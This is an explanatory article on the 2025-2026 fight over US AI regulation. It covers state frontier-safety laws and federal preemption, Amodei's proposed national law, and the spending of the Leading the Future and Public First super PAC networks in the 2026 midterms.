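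Unlike the framework, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would have written the main state duties into federal law before overriding state laws. But OpenAI also backed an executive order Trump signed that month, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days to test a model's cybersecurity risks before release. Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman* notes that this arrangement is voluntary.

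By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither preemption of state AI laws nor a federal frontier safety law, although the American Action Forum, a think tank, had counted at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to POGO.

### Would different state laws be a serious burden?

A developer usually releases one model for the whole country. If fifty states each wrote their own definitions, deadlines and tests, the developer would have to satisfy all of them, and the strictest state would in effect set national policy without voters elsewhere having a say. Legal fees would burden small companies most. Supporters of preemption add that delays from complying with state laws would help Chinese developers, whom state attorneys general would struggle to fine.

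Opponents of preemption reply that a federal ban on state rules does not create a federal standard. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, it would have removed state duties without replacing them, leaving companies' safety plans voluntary. The June 2026 order would not have replaced those duties either, because developers may decline its tests. OpenAI's plan to put the duties in federal law first largely answers this objection, provided that Congress doesn't override state laws before enacting the federal duties.

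The laws that exist so far are much more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | more than 10^26 operations | same |
| Companies with the main duties | revenue above $500 million | same |
| Published safety framework | yes | yes |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

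A developer with $600 million in revenue could publish the same framework for both states, with minor additions. If it discovered a serious but not immediately dangerous incident, it could meet both reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The second law would add some forms, a second agency to deal with and the risk of a second penalty. The two maximum penalties for a first violation total $2 million, or a third of one per cent of the developer's revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue would have none of these main duties.

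The argument is stronger as a prediction about future state laws. Illinois has already added a requirement for a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. If fifty states could each fine the developer $1 million for the same mistake, the total could reach $50 million, about 8 per cent of its revenue. States could also require conflicting tests, and then a developer could no longer satisfy every state by following the strictest rule. For now, though, a developer that objects to the Illinois audit is objecting to a stricter rule, and would have the same complaint if Congress required the audit nationally.

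State laws on hiring software, chatbots and copyright vary more than the frontier laws and can apply to small companies, so Andreessen's warning about startups fits them better than it fits SB 53. Congress could override some of those laws without affecting the frontier laws, but the 2025 moratorium would have covered both.

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a company to get a state's permission before training or releasing a model. Writing frameworks and reporting incidents takes staff time, but it is hard to see how that alone would cause an American developer to lose its lead over China. That concern would be a stronger objection to a law that let the government delay a model.

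### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a national frontier AI safety law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block training that it judged too risky. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

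Regulatory capture usually means that an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable on its face. Anthropic would help design rules for its own market, and it can afford testing that a new rival might struggle to pay for. Few people outside the large developers know how to evaluate these models, so a new agency would probably recruit from those companies and rely on their advice. The power to block training would especially help an established company if officials used it against challengers.

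Carney (2026) made a related criticism in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published in September, before Amodei set out the November plan. He argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI rules because it created them. This is more accurate than Sacks's phrase, since there is no federal frontier regulator yet to capture.

Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic from the first day, and the waiting period would hurt the leading developers most, which counts against Sacks's charge. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days before using its best model for research, a competitor a few months behind could use the time to catch up. Whether the charge is fair depends largely on which companies the law would cover. A rule limited to the few most advanced developers would do little to keep startups out, but one that also required expensive tests of much smaller models would support Sacks's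 suspicion.

Sacks's argument that financial interest discredits Amodei's plan would also discredit the campaign for preemption. Issue One reports that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, still held more than 400 investments in AI-related companies when Trump signed the December 2025 order, which gave Sacks a role in organising challenges to state laws. a16z has invested in more than 142 AI companies and would gain if they avoided new duties. It also has unusually good access to the officials who decide.

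## The Leading the Future super PAC and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate removed preemption from the budget bill, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC network called Leading the Future. The network announced $100 million for the 2026 midterms (Fortune, 2025). It promised to support friendly candidates in both parties and to oppose politicians who, in its view, were holding the AI industry back. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

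Leading the Future's main stated aim was a "national regulatory framework" for AI. NOTUS (2026) calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That description was fair in 2025, because the network ran a $10 million campaign for preemption that year.

The network has two leaders, one from each party. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and is also a strategist for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs a Republican consulting firm.

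Leading the Future collects most of the network's money and passes much of it to two other super PACs, Think Big, which spends on races involving Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on races involving Republicans. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising only in mid-October 2026. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. In June 2026 it admitted that an outside vendor had run anonymous fake accounts on X, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

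### The model taken from crypto

The crypto-backed super PAC Fairshake showed in 2024 how an industry that few voters care about can still worry politicians. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties, and using the rest to punish candidates who oppose the industry. KQED reported that a crypto-backed super PAC spent nearly $10 million in 2024 on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost her Senate race in California. Fairshake also took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat.

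American Mission ran an advertisement promoting Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement mentioned technology investment that would "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the primary. His win is weak evidence of what Texans think of AI laws, but he would still know who had paid for the advertisement.

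*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, as saying that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". An attack on one sponsor of an AI bill might deter many others, because none of them can know who will be next. Leading the Future could not have attacked them all on the scale of its one big target, on which it spent $8 million. All the money it is known to have raised would have paid for about nine such attacks.

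### Announced money and filed money

The donors named in election filings gave about $76 million. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The other gifts were much smaller: $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway, $250,000 from a company of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and apparently $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity.

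Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million is probably $5 million too high, because it seems to count a transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big as new money.

Leading the Future said that its whole network, including its nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at the end of the year. But the super PAC's filing for that period showed $50.3 million raised, NOTUS reported.

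Part of the difference between the $125 million and the $70 million in the bank was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz paid their second $25 million only in February, and Leading the Future was expecting another $25 million from the Brockmans. Without those two sums, the total is $75 million, much closer to the amount in the bank. If donors had already paid the full $125 million, the network would have spent $55 million in about four months, when it had entered only two congressional races.

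The three super PACs then in existence held about $50 million of the network's $70 million. Much of the remaining $20 million was probably in Build American AI.

By April 2026 the announced total had grown to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The super PACs had by then reported about $76 million. The Brockmans' second gift, which never came, would explain $25 million of the gap. The remaining $39 million or so has no public record, so it is impossible to tell how much of it went to the nonprofit and how much was never paid. Articles that say the network has "more than $100 million" are repeating its own figure.

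The network's spending is also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. A watchdog group alleges in a complaint that this broke federal disclosure rules. A super PAC has to report whom it pays, but if it pays a new company that then pays others, the public may learn only that company's name. In October, the FEC had too few members to enforce the law.

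### Brockman's gifts and OpenAI's position

The Brockmans gave their own money to Leading the Future. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Gizmodo (2026). News stories nonetheless often call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC. Axios, for example, predicted "three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers" after the March primaries in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI stated that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, that it did not direct Leading the Future, and that no outside political group represented its views.

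OpenAI and Leading the Future were less separate than that post suggests. OpenAI's Chris Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future. Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe Lehane also picked Vlasto to help run it, and neither organisation denied this when asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded the project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company gave any money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, but that would still show that people inside the network saw Brockman's gift as OpenAI's.

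OpenAI employees objected to the gifts, and some raised more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that about ten days after the company's post, Brockman told staff he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only at the end of September.

By then the network had also changed its position on state laws. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act. Because a16z had long argued against state AI laws, the network's two largest funders now disagreed about them.

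### The Public First network

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. It has the same structure, with a nonprofit (Public First Action) and three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First. Meta, which is not a named donor to either network, set up its own super PACs in 2025 to influence state elections, including one in California.

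When Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing AI regulation, WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, according to Sledge. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC.

Even with the condition, Anthropic's money can increase a nonprofit's election spending, because if Anthropic pays for lobbying and issue advertising, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It could have done so without breaking its promise, because it had other donors.

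Public First Action claimed at the end of June to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had still given only its first $20 million, so about $60 million came from donors whom the group need not name. If the claim is right, the two sides had similar amounts of money. The network that wants more transparency from AI companies discloses less about its own donors than Leading the Future, whose filings show who gave nearly all of its $76 million.

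Public First also supported Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF reported $500,000 from a Public First PAC. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC backing him. His opponent, Connie Chan, argued in a debate that this money put his independence in doubt (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Wiener won the seat, though a first-term member may have little power over AI policy, according to *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (Pho, 2026).

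Leading the Future made no serious attempt to stop Wiener. It spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, all or nearly all of it against one candidate in New York.

### The New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. He made AI safety central to his campaign. He was the obvious target for a network that wanted to discourage state AI bills.

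Published spending figures for the race differ mainly because they count different groups. Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. On the other side, Rogelberg gives $19 million for all the super PACs that favour AI safety laws. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, gives about $15 million for Public First alone, while Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies that Public First spent about $13 million.

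The filings support the lower figure. Jobs and Democracy had about $1 million at the end of March. By the end of June, it had received about $13.3 million from the rest of the network and had $1.3 million left. It can therefore have spent only about $13 million of that money in those three months, which ended just after the primary. Before April, it had spent nearly $470,000 on Bores.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, put $10 million behind another candidate, Micah Lasher. Altogether, outside groups and donors spent more than $40 million, the most in any House primary of 2026. Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind.

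Leading the Future had defeated its main target, but the winner, Lasher, held much the same views on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In the victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" not to expect any influence, and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

It isn't clear that Leading the Future's attacks caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favourite, according to Rogelberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly put him in Congress. Encode supports AI safety laws, so Calvin has a reason to prefer this reading. The $19 million spent on Bores's behalf explains his rise at least as well.

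The race also does not show that money has no effect. The attacks on Bores and Bloomberg's support for Lasher totaled about $18 million, almost as much as the spending for Bores. If the spending on the two sides roughly cancelled out, the result is weak evidence of what either side's money would have achieved alone.

The race was probably a weaker warning to other legislators than Leading the Future had hoped. It showed that the sponsor of an AI safety law might face $8 million of attacks but receive more than twice that in support. A state legislator with no prospect of such support could still find the attacks frightening.

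Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

### The general election

After the primaries, the network spent much less on competitive races. Sledge reported that by 26 October only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

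The table shows some of the closer races. The sums are each network's spending over the whole election cycle, including primaries.

| Race | Candidate | Network and sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, $5.2 million | lost by 4.4 points |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | lost by 5.8 points |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 | lost by 3.3 points |
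| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | won by 5.1 points |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 | lost by 5.1 points |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $274,000 | won by 6.6 points |

The margins and most of the sums come from Sataua, who published them the day after the vote, while officials were still counting. The figure for Graham is a later one from Citation Needed; Sataua gave $4.8 million. The figure for Buckhout comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

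Buckhout's primary victory in North Carolina was a misleading sign of how the general election would go. In March, Axios treated the seat as almost certain to go to Buckhout because the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. Leading the Future spent its money there on the primary. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, and the Democrat, Don Davis, kept the seat.

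Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, made an issue of the industry's support and called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have helped, since voters on the same day rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But Democrats did very well everywhere. Yglesias (2026) writes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the national result was a little over four points better for them than public information had suggested. That difference is about as large as Graham's losing margin and larger than Buckhout's, so both might have lost even without the AI industry's support. The Republican whom Public First backed in Florida also lost.

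### Why a win rate proves little

Super PACs like to advertise their win rates. Fairshake's spokesman said after the election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (about 92 per cent). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56 per cent).

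Nearly all of the 74 favourites would presumably have won if Fairshake had spent nothing. Counting dollars gives a very different impression from counting races, since about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side. (Brown, whose defeat Fairshake had celebrated in 2024, won the other Ohio Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto money.)

Leading the Future spent money in 50 races. If its candidates had been safe in 45 of them and lost the other five, it could still have advertised a 90 per cent success rate. In March it truthfully said it was "proud to back three successful candidates", but Trump had endorsed at least one of the three.

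Backing favourites can still make sense for a donor, because a member of Congress in a safe seat may vote on AI for twenty years and will probably take the donor's calls. Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, two Democratic incumbents from New York, each received about $1 million of support from Think Big. Only their later votes could show whether this support earned any goodwill, and even those may not.

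### The network after the election

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treats this as an admission, but Altman had not donated to Leading the Future and had good reason to distance OpenAI from it. He also spoke a month before the general election. The donors' behavior is stronger evidence, since Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September, and an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted giving.

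Hashim and Irwin think the group bet against public opinion, because voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation". They may be right, but voters can want regulation without basing their vote on it. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance. Some of the network's choices are harder to explain, such as spending $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

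Leading the Future's super PACs spent $37.6 million on races, half of it supporting Republicans, but Democrats won control of Congress. The network also spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats, so it has some allies in the new majority, and it has just over $20 million left. Hashim and Irwin predicted in October that it would regroup with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028. That would mean abandoning one part of Fairshake's method, its reliance on allies in both parties.
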